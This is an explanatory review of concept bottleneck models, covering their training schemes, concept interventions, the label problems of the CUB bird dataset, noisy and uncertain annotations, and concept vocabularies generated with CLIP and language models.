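# Concept bottleneck models: expert-labelled and weakly supervised concepts compared

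## What a concept bottleneck model is, and where its concepts come from

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a machine-learning model that first predicts a fixed list of named properties of the input, such as "bone spur present" or "has black wings", and then predicts the answer from those properties alone. The properties are called concepts, and the list is the model's concept vocabulary. Most CBMs classify images. Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 100 CBM papers in *What's in the Bottle?* and found that over 80% deal only with image classification.

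The name comes from *Concept Bottleneck Models* by Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020). In their main example, a radiologist uses a model that grades arthritis in knee x-rays. She may want to know whether the model detected a narrowed joint space, or what grade it would predict if she specified that the x-ray showed a bone spur. An ordinary neural network predicts the grade directly from pixels and has no separate component representing joint space or bone spurs that she could inspect or change.

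### The two stages

In a concept bottleneck model, an encoder g predicts a list c of k concept values from the input x, and a predictor f predicts the label y from those values, so the model's output is f(g(x)). The encoder is usually a deep network, as opaque as any other. The predictor is usually a single linear layer, which scores each class by a weighted sum of the concept values. Since f receives only these k values, a reader can see everything that went into the final step, but not how g computed the values. To build such a model, Koh and colleagues take an existing network, resize one layer to k neurons and add a training term that trains each neuron to match one concept. The model needs concept labels only during training.

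Other designs use concepts without the bottleneck. A network can predict the label and the concepts separately from shared features, but changing a concept value then has no effect on the label because no path leads from the concepts to the label. If f instead receives the raw input as well as the concepts, the extra path may carry the same information as a concept that somebody has just corrected, which could weaken the correction's effect on the label.

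The bottleneck relies on the strong assumption that, given the concepts, the input holds no further information about the label, which Knab and colleagues formulate as conditional independence. Few concept vocabularies are complete enough to satisfy it. When something relevant is missing, either the model loses accuracy or the values of other concepts carry the missing information.

### Three ways to train it

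Each training example consists of an input, its concept labels and its class label. Let Lc measure how far a predicted concept is from its label, and Ly how far the predicted class is from the true one. The index i runs over examples and j over concepts. Koh and colleagues compare three training schemes.

Independent training fits the two halves separately:

- g minimises Σᵢ Σⱼ Lc(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ)
- f minimises Σᵢ Ly(f(cᵢ), yᵢ)

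The predictor f learns from the concept labels themselves, so mistakes by the encoder g don't affect its training, and the class labels don't affect the encoder. But in use, f receives g's predictions, including errors it wasn't trained to handle.

Sequential training fits g in the same way, freezes it, and then fits f to the predicted concepts:

- f minimises Σᵢ Ly(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ)

f can now adapt, for instance by putting less weight on a concept that g predicts badly. The encoder still learns only from concept labels.

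Joint training fits both halves at once:

- f and g minimise Σᵢ [ Ly(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ Lc(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ) ]

In joint training, the encoder can also shift its concept values away from the concept labels when that improves the final prediction. The weight λ determines how heavily training penalises these shifts. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network with a narrow layer, and as λ grows, it approaches the sequential model. Koh and colleagues chose λ = 1 for knee x-rays and 0.01 for bird photographs, after searching for the highest task accuracy that kept concept accuracy high. Joint and sequential training both allow leakage, in which a concept's value carries information about the task label that isn't part of the concept's meaning.

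### An intervention, with numbers

An intervention replaces a predicted concept value with a corrected one and recomputes the answer, without retraining the model. Suppose a model has two concepts and two classes, where class A scores 2·c1 − c2 and class B scores −c1 + 2·c2. For some image, the encoder predicts c1 = 0.4 and c2 = 0.6. Class A then gets 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 and class B gets −0.4 + 1.2 = 0.8, so the model answers B. A person sees that the first concept is clearly present in the image and sets c1 to 1, leaving c2 at 0.6. Class A now gets 2 − 0.6 = 1.4 and class B gets −1 + 1.2 = 0.2, so the answer changes to A.

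The same sums also explain the model's prediction when nobody corrects anything. The model first predicted class B because the second concept added 1.2 to that class's score.

The example is easy because its concept values run from 0 to 1. In the sequential and joint models that Koh and colleagues trained on birds, f takes unbounded raw scores, so there is no obvious number to type in for "present". Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of a concept's scores in the training data when the concept was present and the 5th when it was absent. An intervention changes a value within the model and does not imply that the concept causes the outcome in the world. Swelling may help to predict arthritis without causing it, and correcting the model's value for swelling can still improve the grade. The correction does require the unit labelled "swelling" to track swelling. Where concept accuracy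 is low, Koh and colleagues would not expect interventions to give meaningful results.

### From attribute classifiers to vision-language models

The design was in use before it was called a concept bottleneck model. In *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification* (2009), Kumar, Berg and colleagues used it to decide whether two photographs show the same person. They trained 65 classifiers for describable traits such as "goatee" or "eyeglasses" and fed the outputs for both photographs to a final classifier. They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to provide the labels, and kept a label only if three workers agreed. In a month they collected over 125,000 labels for less than $5,000, or at most four cents each. With the attributes, the error rate was about 24% lower than that of the best earlier method.

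They also built a version without attribute labels. Its "simile" classifiers measure how closely a region of a face, such as the mouth, resembles the same region in one of 60 reference people, so the training images need to be labelled only with the names of the people shown. This version cut the error by about 26%, and combining the two versions cut it by about 32%. The simile traits were slightly more useful for the task than the labelled attributes, but they could be described only by their resemblance to a particular person.

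In the same year, Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, used concepts to recognise animals for which they had no training images. They relied instead on descriptions in terms of 85 attributes, such as shape and colour. According to ISTA's *A dataset for Attribute Based Classification* (2009), the attribute values come from a table in a 1991 psychology paper. They record how strongly people associate each attribute with each of 50 kinds of animal, and every picture of an animal is given the values for its kind.

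Very large vocabularies that took little labelling effort followed almost at once. Torresani, Szummer and Fitzgibbon (2010), in *Efficient Object Category Recognition Using Classemes*, took 2,659 entries from an ontology of visual concepts, collected pictures for each from Bing image search and trained a detector on whatever the search returned. A simple linear classifier using these "classemes" came fairly close to the best systems of the day, with 36% accuracy against 42%, even after compression to 200 bytes per image. The researchers accepted that such detectors often encode "ancillary image characteristics" instead of the category they are named after. Dartmouth's *weighted classemes*, a companion web page, lists the detectors with the largest weights, positive or negative, for each class. For fire engines they include plausible concepts such as "fire station" and "dump truck", but for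 the planet Mars they are "cargo airplane", "whale", "crustacean", "disc" and "basin".

End-to-end neural networks soon overtook attribute-based models in accuracy, and concepts were then used mainly for problems with very few training images. Around 2018, a few specialised systems began using concepts again, including one for diagnosing retinal disease. The general revival began in 2020, when Koh and colleagues showed how to turn almost any network into a CBM if somebody had labelled the concepts. Knab and colleagues' survey includes two papers from 2020 and fifty from 2025.

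Much of that growth depends on vision-language models (VLMs), which learn from images and text together. The most widely used is CLIP, introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) and trained on 400 million images from the internet with their accompanying text. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a point in a shared space. CLIP measures the similarity of an image and a text by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 when both point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training on a batch of N true pairs raises the similarity of those pairs and lowers it for the N² − N wrong pairings, of which there are about a billion in each batch of 32,768 that Radford and colleagues used.

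A vision-language model (VLM) such as CLIP can score how well a phrase like "a bird with black wings" matches a photograph, so no annotator has to supply the concept score. These scores are harder to interpret than labels because no fixed value marks where "present" begins. *CLIP-QDA* (Kazmierczak, Berthier and colleagues, 2023) plotted the scores for "pointy-eared" over pictures of cats and cars and found two peaks, one at low scores for the cars and one at high scores for the cats. Other VLMs can answer questions in words, so a researcher can ask whether the concept appears in the image and record a yes or a no.

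### What "source of supervision" runs together

Four datasets recur in the comparisons. CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011) contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, which crowd workers labelled for attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. OAI, the Osteoarthritis Initiative, contains knee x-rays that radiologists graded for severity of arthritis and signs such as bone spurs. CelebA contains about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, labelled by hand for 40 attributes such as hair colour and glasses. Shapes3d contains computer-generated scenes of simple objects that vary in shape, colour, orientation and background. Each scene is described by 42 yes-or-no concepts, whose true values are known from how the scene was generated.

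Knab and colleagues argue that sorting models built on such data into "expert" and "automatic" hides two decisions, which they call concept semantics (which concepts to use and what they mean) and concept grounding (how the model connects them to patterns in the data). One person can choose the concepts while another person or a model labels the examples. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, for example, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) kept the human-made vocabularies of CUB, CelebA and Shapes3d but used VLMs to label the examples. Kazmierczak and colleagues likewise let experts guide the choice of concepts and used CLIP to score them.

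The size of the vocabulary usually changes along with these choices, as does whether a label describes a single image or a whole class. The table gives an example of each combination in common use.

| Who wrote the vocabulary | Who or what labelled the examples | Number of concepts | What a label describes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical specialists | Radiologists | 10 | One x-ray | OAI, as used by Koh and colleagues |
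| Researchers | Crowd workers | 65 | One photograph | Kumar and colleagues |
| Researchers | Crowd workers, by majority vote | 112 | A whole species | CUB, as used by Koh and colleagues |
| Psychologists | People judging kinds of animal | 85 | A whole class | Lampert and colleagues |
| People | A VLM | 39 to 112 | One image | Debole and colleagues |
| An existing ontology | Web image search | 2,659 | One image | Torresani and colleagues |
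| A language model | A VLM | Up to about 10,000 | One image | Label-free CBM, Language-in-a-Bottle |
| Nobody in advance: an algorithm finds patterns and CLIP names them | The same algorithm | Often hundreds or thousands | One image | Discover-then-Name |

Some methods mix expert and machine labelling. *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) describes one that starts from a few expert labels and spreads them to nearby images in a VLM's embedding space. Among the models that Knab and colleagues classify, none combines a vocabulary written entirely by a language model with concept labels that come entirely from existing annotation. That makes it hard to tell from the literature whether a machine-written vocabulary is a problem in itself or only when combined with machine labels.

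The term "expert-labelled" also includes labels that no expert assigned. In CUB, a single crowd worker rather than a birder supplied each label, and workers disagreed over whether a belly was red or rufous. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species, so if more than half of the crows were labelled as having black wings, every crow was given that label. They then kept the 112 of 312 attributes that applied to at least ten species. As a result, the training data contain at most 200 different sets of concept labels, one per species, and a crow is labelled black-winged even when its wings are out of view. Radiologists did read the OAI x-rays, with two assessing each one for joint space narrowing but only one assessing the other signs. Nobody assessed those other signs in participants who never reached a certain grade of arthritis, and the dataset's users filled in zeros.

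### Accuracy, transparency and meaning

Comparing the two ways of supplying concepts involves separate questions. One is how accurate a CBM's final predictions are relative to those of a model without a bottleneck, which is either an end-to-end network or a linear probe (a linear classifier trained directly on a network's internal features).

Transparency concerns whether a person can follow the step from concepts to answer and change the answer by correcting a concept. It depends a good deal on the predictor's size. A linear predictor for the 200 species of CUB has 22,400 weights with 112 concepts and two million with 10,000, though training can force most of them to zero.

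The third question is whether a concept unit represents the concept it is named after. The usual measure is concept accuracy, the match between predicted concepts and reference labels. A model can have low concept accuracy and still classify accurately. Debole and colleagues give the example of a model that wrongly detects a necktie in a photograph and uses it to classify the celebrity as male, so the explanation is false even if the classification is right.

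Comparing a typical pair of published results on CUB does not isolate the effect of the labeller. One model may use 112 crowd-labelled attributes and an image encoder fine-tuned on birds, while the other uses thousands of phrases generated by a language model and scored by CLIP. If the second model does better, the cause could be the vocabulary, the labeller, the number of concepts or the image encoder.

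## Models trained on concepts labelled by people

Most of the evidence on human-labelled concepts builds on experiments by Koh and colleagues, who trained the same kinds of model on two datasets with very different labels. In OAI, radiologists assessed each knee x-ray individually. CUB is a set of bird photographs in which all birds of a species have the same labels. Later work has examined the bird labels most closely and found that they make concept bottleneck models (CBMs) look better than they are.

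### Accuracy on x-rays and birds

On OAI, the models predicted the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, a standard measure of how severe knee arthritis is. The data include 36,369 observations of the knees of 4,172 patients. Koh and colleagues merged the two lowest grades, which left a scale from 0 to 3, and measured error as root mean square error (RMSE), roughly the typical distance between the predicted grade and the true one. They kept 10 of the 18 signs of arthritis recorded in the dataset. Each of the other eight was absent from at least 95% of the x-rays, so there were too few examples to learn from, and including these signs made the predicted grades less accurate. On CUB, the error is the share of birds assigned to the wrong species.

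Two comparison models lacked a working bottleneck. The standard model had the same layers as a CBM but was not trained on concepts. The multitask model learned to predict both the concepts and the answer, but did not have to base the answer on the concepts.

| Model | OAI grade error (RMSE) | CUB species error | OAI concept error (RMSE) | CUB concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | 0.435 | 24.0% | 0.529 | 3.4% |
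| Sequential CBM | 0.418 | 24.3% | 0.527 | 3.4% |
| Joint CBM | 0.418 | 19.9% | 0.543 | 3.1% |
| Standard | 0.441 | 17.5% | 0.680 (linear probe) | 9.3% (linear probe) |
| Multitask | 0.425 | 16.2% | – | – |

On the x-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. The joint and sequential models beat the standard one by more than the variation between training runs, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the data to match it. On the birds, the bottleneck raised error by 2.4 percentage points with joint training and 6.5 with independent training. It also didn't reduce the amount of data needed by a comparable margin, although the joint model did slightly better than the standard one when trained on few photographs.

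The multitask model did about as well as the best CBMs on x-rays and better than all of them on birds, which suggests that concept labels help as an extra training signal whether or not the model has a bottleneck. The case for the bottleneck therefore depends more on what people can do with the concepts than on accuracy.

OAI is also a favourable case because radiologists use these same signs to assign the grade. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, gave a predictor the true values of all ten concepts and obtained an RMSE of only 0.16, so the concepts nearly determine the grade. Using zeros for missing assessments may also help, because any non-zero bone-spur label then indicates that somebody had already diagnosed arthritis.

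The last two columns of the table concern linear probes, which a researcher can train to recover each concept from the internal features of a finished network instead of building a CBM. Koh and colleagues found that such probes made larger errors than the CBMs on both datasets. On OAI, the average correlation between predicted and true concepts was 0.84 for the CBMs and 0.72 for the probes. They concluded that if developers already know which concepts practitioners use, it is better to train on them directly than to hope that a network has learned them by itself.

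### Correcting the concepts

Koh and colleagues simulated a radiologist working with the model by replacing its predicted concepts with the dataset's labels, one at a time, in an order fixed on separate data. Correcting two of the ten concepts lowered the RMSE on OAI from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Most of the concept labels came from a single radiologist, whereas two had read each x-ray to grade it. The result therefore suggests that a radiologist and a model together might do better than either alone, but no radiologist took part in the test.

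How much a correction helped depended on how the model had been trained. The independent model was slightly less accurate than the others before any correction, but the most accurate once all ten concepts were corrected. Its predictor had been trained on true concept labels, which are what a correction supplies. A joint model trained with very little weight on the concepts (λ = 0.01 instead of 1) became slightly worse when true values replaced its own. Its concept values had moved away from the labelled concepts during training, so its predictor had learned to rely on values that represented something else.

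The form of the predictor mattered too. When Koh and colleagues replaced the small three-layer network they used on OAI with a single linear layer, accuracy before any correction hardly changed, but corrections helped less. They had no explanation for this. The finding is awkward because a linear layer is much easier for a person to follow.

On CUB, each correction covered a whole group of attributes, such as all the wing colours, on the assumption that a person would name the colour. Corrections lowered the error substantially, but only after several groups had been corrected, partly because the order was random. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) compared ways of choosing what to correct next. Correcting single attributes at random took 43 corrections to halve the error on CUB, while starting with the attributes the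 model predicted with the least certainty took 12.

### A change of background

Koh and colleagues also tested whether concepts protect a model from misleading cues. They cut the birds out of the CUB photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In training, each species always appeared against one kind of background. In testing, they shuffled the pairings, so a cuckoo shown on forest paths in training might appear in a coffee shop. The standard model got 62.7% of these test images wrong, compared with 48.2% for the joint and independent CBMs and 49.6% for the sequential one.

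Koh and colleagues think CBMs rely less on the background because several species share each concept. In the training data, the background perfectly predicts the species but is a poor predictor of whether the wings are black, because black wings occur against many backgrounds. The protection was only partial, as the CBMs still misidentified almost half of the birds and their concept error roughly doubled, to about 7%. Koh and colleagues also do not expect an arbitrary list of concepts to make a model more robust.

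### What the bird labels record

All of these figures are calculated as if the concept labels were correct. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) checks how far this is justified for CUB by comparing the crowd workers' original per-image labels, which include a certainty rating for each judgement, with the class-level labels produced by majority vote.

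The two sets agree on about 82% of image-attribute pairs. Agreement rises only to 84% among the roughly 55% of pairs where the workers were fully certain, so hesitant guesses are not the main cause of the conflicts. In almost two thirds of the conflicts, the worker marked the attribute as present but the class-level label is "absent", for example because the sexes differ in plumage and the vote keeps only the more common version. In the rest, the worker marked the attribute as absent but the class-level label is "present", typically because the bird's pose or the framing hides something that most of its species have. Workers also made mistakes, such as recording belly and tail attributes for a photograph that shows only the bird's head.

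The class-level labels inflate concept accuracy. A model that reported exactly what the workers saw in each photograph would score about 82% against these labels, while the CBMs of Koh and colleagues scored about 97%. A model can score that high by recognising the species and then giving the attributes listed for it, including those of parts not visible in the photograph. When Saralajew and colleagues trained a joint CBM on class-level labels, it scored 94.8% against class-level labels but only 81.1% against per-image labels.

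Training on the per-image labels instead produced a concept accuracy of 80.2%, and even this figure overstates how well the model recognises concepts. Most attributes are absent from most birds, so a model can score well by predicting "absent" most of the time. The AUC avoids this problem. It is the probability that a model gives a higher score to an image with the concept than to one without it, where 50% is chance. The joint CBM reached an AUC of 64% with per-image labels and 89% with class-level labels.

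### How class-level labels affect interventions

Simulated corrections on CUB also benefit from the vote. Each species has its own combination of 112 class-level labels, so supplying all of them identifies the species. Shin and colleagues found that the error fell to zero once they had corrected every concept. But when Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on the workers' actual per-image labels, the best identified only 37.5% of the birds. They do not treat this as a strict limit, since the labels are noisy and yes-or-no answers omit gradations that a model can detect. But real users can enter only what they see in a photograph, so the lower figure is a better guide to what their corrections can achieve.

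The vote can also make a user's accurate correction harmful. Most black terns in CUB have black underparts, but some have white ones. Shin and colleagues showed that a model trained on class-level labels tends to classify a black tern with white underparts correctly only if it wrongly predicts that they are black. A user who corrects the colour to "white" may therefore push the model towards another species. They point out that the same mechanism would be more troubling with concepts such as race or gender.

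Hidden body parts cause another problem. Researchers commonly set an attribute to zero during an intervention if the part is not visible, as Koh and colleagues did. To isolate the effect, Shin and colleagues tested only photographs for which the model had already predicted every concept correctly, so interventions should have changed nothing. The error rose with further interventions until it was more than seven times as high as at the start. For the predictor, a black tern has black wings even when they are out of view, so setting that attribute to zero gives it the wrong input.

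Even when specialists label the concepts, though, correcting them may not reduce a model's error. Shin and colleagues repeated their tests on SkinCon, a collection of skin disease photographs labelled by medical experts. The error remained at about 29% even with every concept corrected, and corrections increased the average error of the sequential and joint models. The researchers suspect that the list of concepts leaves out much of what distinguishes the diagnoses.

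### The other datasets

CUB's faults matter more because the field relies on it so heavily. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026), which also introduces synthetic benchmarks, reviewed 123 papers published since 2020 and checked the ten datasets they used most. CUB appears in 72 of the papers, more than three times as many as the next dataset. In the table, "noisy" means that the concept labels contain errors or uncertainty, and "missing" means that some values were never recorded.

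| Dataset | Task | Papers | Noisy | Missing | Subjective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | Bird species | 72 | yes | yes | yes |
| AwA2 | Animal species | 22 | yes | yes | no |
| CelebA | Facial attributes | 21 | yes | no | yes |
| SkinCon | Type of skin lesion | 15 | yes | no | yes |
| Derm7pt | Melanoma | 10 | no | no | yes |
| CheXpert | Chest abnormalities | 7 | yes | yes | yes |
| OAI | Severity of arthritis | 6 | could not check | yes | no |
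| PH2 | Melanoma | 4 | no | no | yes |
| CEBaB | Restaurant rating | 4 | yes | yes | yes |
| DTD | Texture of materials | 4 | no | no | yes |

All ten datasets have at least one of these problems. Skirzyński and colleagues add that correcting a concept has no clear practical purpose in five of them, including CUB. The datasets where it does are all medical, and the papers use them far less. One of these, CheXpert, has human concept labels only in a limited sense, because a program extracted its training labels from radiologists' written reports. OAI has only one reading for most signs, so nobody can tell from the data how often radiologists would have disagreed.

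### What wrong labels do to a model

The audits show that human labels contain errors, but they don't measure how much harm the errors do. Park, Mun and colleagues measured this in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* by adding errors to the labels in CUB and AwA2, a set of 37,322 animal pictures with 85 attributes. They flipped each yes-or-no concept label with a fixed probability, independently of the others, and then trained CBMs that combined a linear predictor with the image network Koh and colleagues had used for birds. Besides accuracy, they calculated a concept alignment score, which measures how well a model's internal representations match the true concepts.

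| Share of labels flipped | CUB task accuracy | CUB concept accuracy | CUB concept alignment | CUB task accuracy, all concepts corrected | AwA2 task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74.3% | 96.5% | 84.3% | 99.8% | 86.5% |
| 20% | 50.3% | 91.6% | 71.8% | 95.7% | 82.3% |
| 40% | 4.0% | 85.4% | 58.4% | 53.1% | 41.9% |

With 40% of concept labels flipped, the CUB model was nearly useless, though its concept accuracy still looked respectable. Even when every concept was corrected to its true value, it did worse than the model trained on clean labels did without corrections, because its predictor had learned from corrupted concepts. Flipping species labels at the same rates did much less damage.

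Flipped labels affect rare concepts most. Suppose that 10% of the images show an attribute, which is close to the average ratio that Koh and colleagues give for CUB. If 40% of the labels flip, 6% of all images keep a correct "present" label and 36% gain a false one. The dataset then marks the attribute as present in 42% of the images, but only one in seven of those shows it.

Mislabelling harmed some concepts much more than others. Park and colleagues call a concept "susceptible" if its accuracy falls by more than the average, and about 23% of concepts met this definition. With 40% of labels flipped, the models predicted susceptible concepts correctly 39.6% of the time and the others 98.6% of the time. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the most weight in the prediction of the model trained on clean labels were all susceptible. Average accuracy over the 112 concepts hides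 this, because the model remains accurate on many that do little to identify the bird.

Their remedy has two parts. The first is sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for weights w at which the loss stays low even after a small disturbance ε:

- minimise over w the largest value of loss(w + ε) for any ε no longer than ρ

A model with such weights depends less on the exact labels it was trained on. The second part is to correct the concepts the model is least certain about while it is in use, since these are often the susceptible ones. With 20% of the labels flipped, the new training method alone raised task accuracy on CUB from 50% to 54%, and five well-chosen corrections per image raised it to 75%, about the level of the clean model. With 40% flipped, accuracy reached only 12% with the new training method and ten corrections.

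Real errors are less evenly spread than these. A worker who mistakes rufous for red will probably do so again with the next bird, and a model can average out random errors more easily than repeated ones. Park and colleagues also tried a version in which concept labels were wrong only when the species label was wrong, and they still found the link between uncertainty and susceptibility. The CUB audit provides a rough check against real labels. The joint CBM of Saralajew and colleagues identified 73% of the birds after training on class-level labels and 58% after training on per-image labels. The two sets of labels differ in about 18% of cases. That loss in accuracy is smaller than the one from 20% random flips, but the two studies used different image networks, and many of the differences between the label sets are not errors.

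### Annotators who are unsure

An annotator may also not know the answer. In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when the person correcting a model says "probably" instead of "yes". They worked mainly with concept embedding models (CEMs), a CBM variant that gives the predictor a list of numbers for each concept instead of a single score. In simulations with chest x-rays and handwritten digits, models trained on definite labels gained much less from uncertain corrections than from certain ones. Training on labels between 0 and 1 made the models more robust, as long as the labels were not too vague.

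Real uncertainty is harder to use. The original CUB workers could mark a judgement as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely", and researchers have to turn these words into numbers. Collins and colleagues tried several probabilities for "probably" and found that the choice could greatly change the accuracy after correction. The word also doesn't specify which alternatives the worker had in mind. A worker who marks a beak's shape as "probably" right may be unsure whether it is "dagger" or "pointed" but quite sure that it isn't rounded. Spreading the doubt over every shape made the corrections considerably less useful.

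In CUB-S, a new set of labels, people stated a probability for each option they considered plausible. The 89 participants, recruited online, each described two birds in all 28 groups of attributes, which produced 4,984 annotations. Most participants were reasonably well calibrated, meaning their probabilities roughly matched how often they were right, but a few were far off. On average, they overestimated the probability of likely options and underestimated that of unlikely ones, often rounding to 100 or 0. Their answers were compared with the old CUB labels averaged over each species, so some apparent errors may be accurate descriptions of an unusual bird.

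When Collins and colleagues used the new annotations as corrections, some changed the model's answer from wrong to right and others from right to wrong. Models trained on uncertain labels coped somewhat better but still had this problem. The test was hard because about half of the photographs were ones the models usually got wrong, and the participants were not bird experts. Even so, the results show that the usual simulations, which assume every correction is certain and accurate, are a best case.

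### Whether a concept responds to the right part of the image

A concept unit can match its labels and still depend on something other than the concept. Margeloiu and colleagues tested this on OAI with CBMs that each used only one of the ten concepts. The true value of a single concept predicts the grade poorly, with an RMSE between 0.59 and 0.80. The joint CBMs achieved an RMSE between 0.44 and 0.50, almost as good as the standard model without a bottleneck. Their only unit must have carried information about the grade beyond its concept, which is leakage in a model trained on radiologists' labels. The RMSEs of the sequential and independent models were much closer to those obtained from the true concept.

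Margeloiu and colleagues also used saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to a model's output, to examine which parts of a picture the models used to predict each concept. In CBMs trained on CUB, the maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg colour" left out the leg. This happened in both independent and joint models, so leakage from joint training cannot be the whole reason. They caution that existing saliency methods may not suit this purpose.

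Class-level labels may explain why models predict concepts from the wrong parts of an image, because nothing in the labels links "grey legs" to the legs. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, tested whether better labels solve this problem. They generated 10,000 pictures of three playing cards for each of three versions of their dataset. The concepts were the cards, the task was to name the poker hand, and every label was correct. In two versions, pictures of the same type of hand could show different cards. In the third, each type of hand always contained the same three cards, which imitates the class-level labels of CUB.

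With varied cards, most concepts drew between 70% and 80% of their positive evidence from the right card, against 30% to 40% in a network trained without concepts. With fixed hands, most concepts did not rely mainly on the right card. The two, three and four of hearts always appeared together, so the model could not learn which was which. The four of clubs appeared in two hands, with different cards in each, and the model did find the right place for it. Concept accuracy did not reveal this problem, as it was above 99.9% in all three versions and highest in the one with fixed hands.

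The improvement was less clear on CheXpert's chest x-rays. Furby and colleagues compared the saliency maps with outlines that radiologists had drawn around each abnormality. The model trained on labels for each x-ray used different regions for different concepts, but even for the best concept, slightly under 40% of the evidence lay inside the outline. The model trained on artificial class-level labels used much the same region for every concept. It still scored better on some concepts, such as "lung opacity", because that region happened to suit them. CheXpert's labels are uncertain, and the model trained on per-image labels predicted concepts with only 75% accuracy, so the effect of accurate labels on real x-rays remains untested.

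Saralajew and colleagues made the most direct comparison for birds. They built a CBM in which each concept score comes from a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels, so they could trace the score to its exact source without a saliency map. They trained it once on class-level labels and once on per-image labels for the same 112 attributes. They then checked whether the patch that determined each score was close to the right body part, using the positions recorded in CUB.

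| Body part | Class-level labels | Per-image labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head and bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With class-level labels, the model relied mostly on the head, whatever the concept. The head is the best guide to the species, and the species determines all the labels. Per-image labels corrected much of this for the body and wings, but hardly any of it for the tail and legs. They also made the model less accurate. A linear classifier using its concept scores identified 25% of the birds, compared with 43% with class-level labels.

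Ordinary CBMs seem to get much of their accuracy on CUB from image regions outside the relevant part. When Saralajew and colleagues replaced the patch-based network with one that uses the whole image, concept accuracy on class-level labels rose from 90% to 96% and species accuracy from 43% to 72%. They do not attribute the whole difference to the wider field of view, because changing the network may have altered other things too.

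They also blurred the body part that a concept refers to and measured how much the concept's score changed. In a CEM trained on class-level labels, where scores run from 0 to 1, the score fell by only 0.034 on average, barely more than after blurring a random area. Blurring the body part changed the predicted species in 19% of cases.

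## How concept labels are produced without annotators

Hand labelling restricts concept bottleneck models (CBMs) to datasets that someone has paid to label with concepts. Since 2022, researchers have mostly taken concept labels from other models, such as CLIP, an object detector or a vision-language model (VLM) that answers questions about images. The methods differ in where the concept vocabulary comes from, whether each label is a score or a yes/no value, and which parts of the network they train.

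### Concepts as directions in a network's features

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, start from a finished network, which turns each image x into a list of features f(x). For a concept such as "stripes", they take 50 pairs of images, one with stripes and one without, and train a linear classifier to separate the two groups by their features. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, cᵢ, represents the concept. An image's concept value measures how far its features extend in that direction:

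- value of concept i = f(x)·cᵢ / ‖cᵢ‖²

For an image with features (3, 1) and a concept with direction (1, 1), the concept's value is (3 + 1) / 2 = 2. The network and the directions then stay fixed, and training fits only a sparse linear predictor from concept values to classes.

The method of Yuksekgonul and colleagues still needs people to label examples, but only about a hundred per concept, and the examples can come from another dataset. To separate benign from malignant skin lesions, they used eight concepts labelled in a different collection of images. Their model reached an AUC of 94.7%, compared with 96.3% for the original network.

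If the network is CLIP, text can replace the example images, and CLIP's embedding of the word "stripes" serves as the direction for that concept. This version took its vocabulary from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts (for example, that cats have whiskers). On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy rose from 52% with 170 labelled concepts to 60% with 527 text concepts. The vocabulary also tripled, so the gain doesn't show that text is a better source than labels. Without a bottleneck, the same CLIP encoder reached 70%.

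When the concept vocabulary is too limited for the task, Yuksekgonul and colleagues add a residual path, a second linear predictor r that receives the features directly. The model's output becomes g(concept values) + r(f(x)). They train r last, with everything else frozen, so that it supplies what the concepts miss. On CIFAR-100, the residual path raised accuracy from 52% to 68%. The 16-point gain comes from unnamed features that bypass the concepts, so the model no longer has a true bottleneck.

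The residual path also makes the model harder to correct. In ten tests, a class always appeared with an unrelated object in the training images, such as tables with dogs, but appeared without that object in the test images. Deleting the misleading concept from the predictor and rescaling the remaining weights raised accuracy by 9 points in the model without a residual path but by only 6 in the model with one, presumably because the path still carried information about the unrelated object.

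Networks other than CLIP have no text encoder to supply concept directions. For these networks, *Concepts from Representations* (2026) suggests asking a language model to judge from image captions which images contain a concept, then using those images as examples to compute the concept's direction.

### Vocabularies written by a language model

ConceptNet contains little about specialised subjects, so later methods use a language model to generate the vocabulary. For the method usually called LaBo, described in *Language in a Bottle*, Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 write 500 sentences about each class. A second language model split the sentences into phrases, so "The hen is brown and has a white chest" became "brown" and "white chest". After removing class names, the researchers chose 50 phrases for each class, or 10,000 for the 200 species in CUB.

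For a class y with candidate phrases S, LaBo looks for the subset C that maximises

- F(C) = α · Σ D(c) + β · Σ max φ(s, c)

The first sum adds up D(c) over the chosen phrases c, where D(c) is high when CLIP matches c to images of only a few classes. The second sum adds up the similarity φ between each candidate s and the chosen phrase closest to it, which favours a varied selection. Adding a phrase to a selection never increases F by more than adding it to a subset of that selection would. For functions of this kind, picking the best remaining phrase at each step gives a result close to the optimum.

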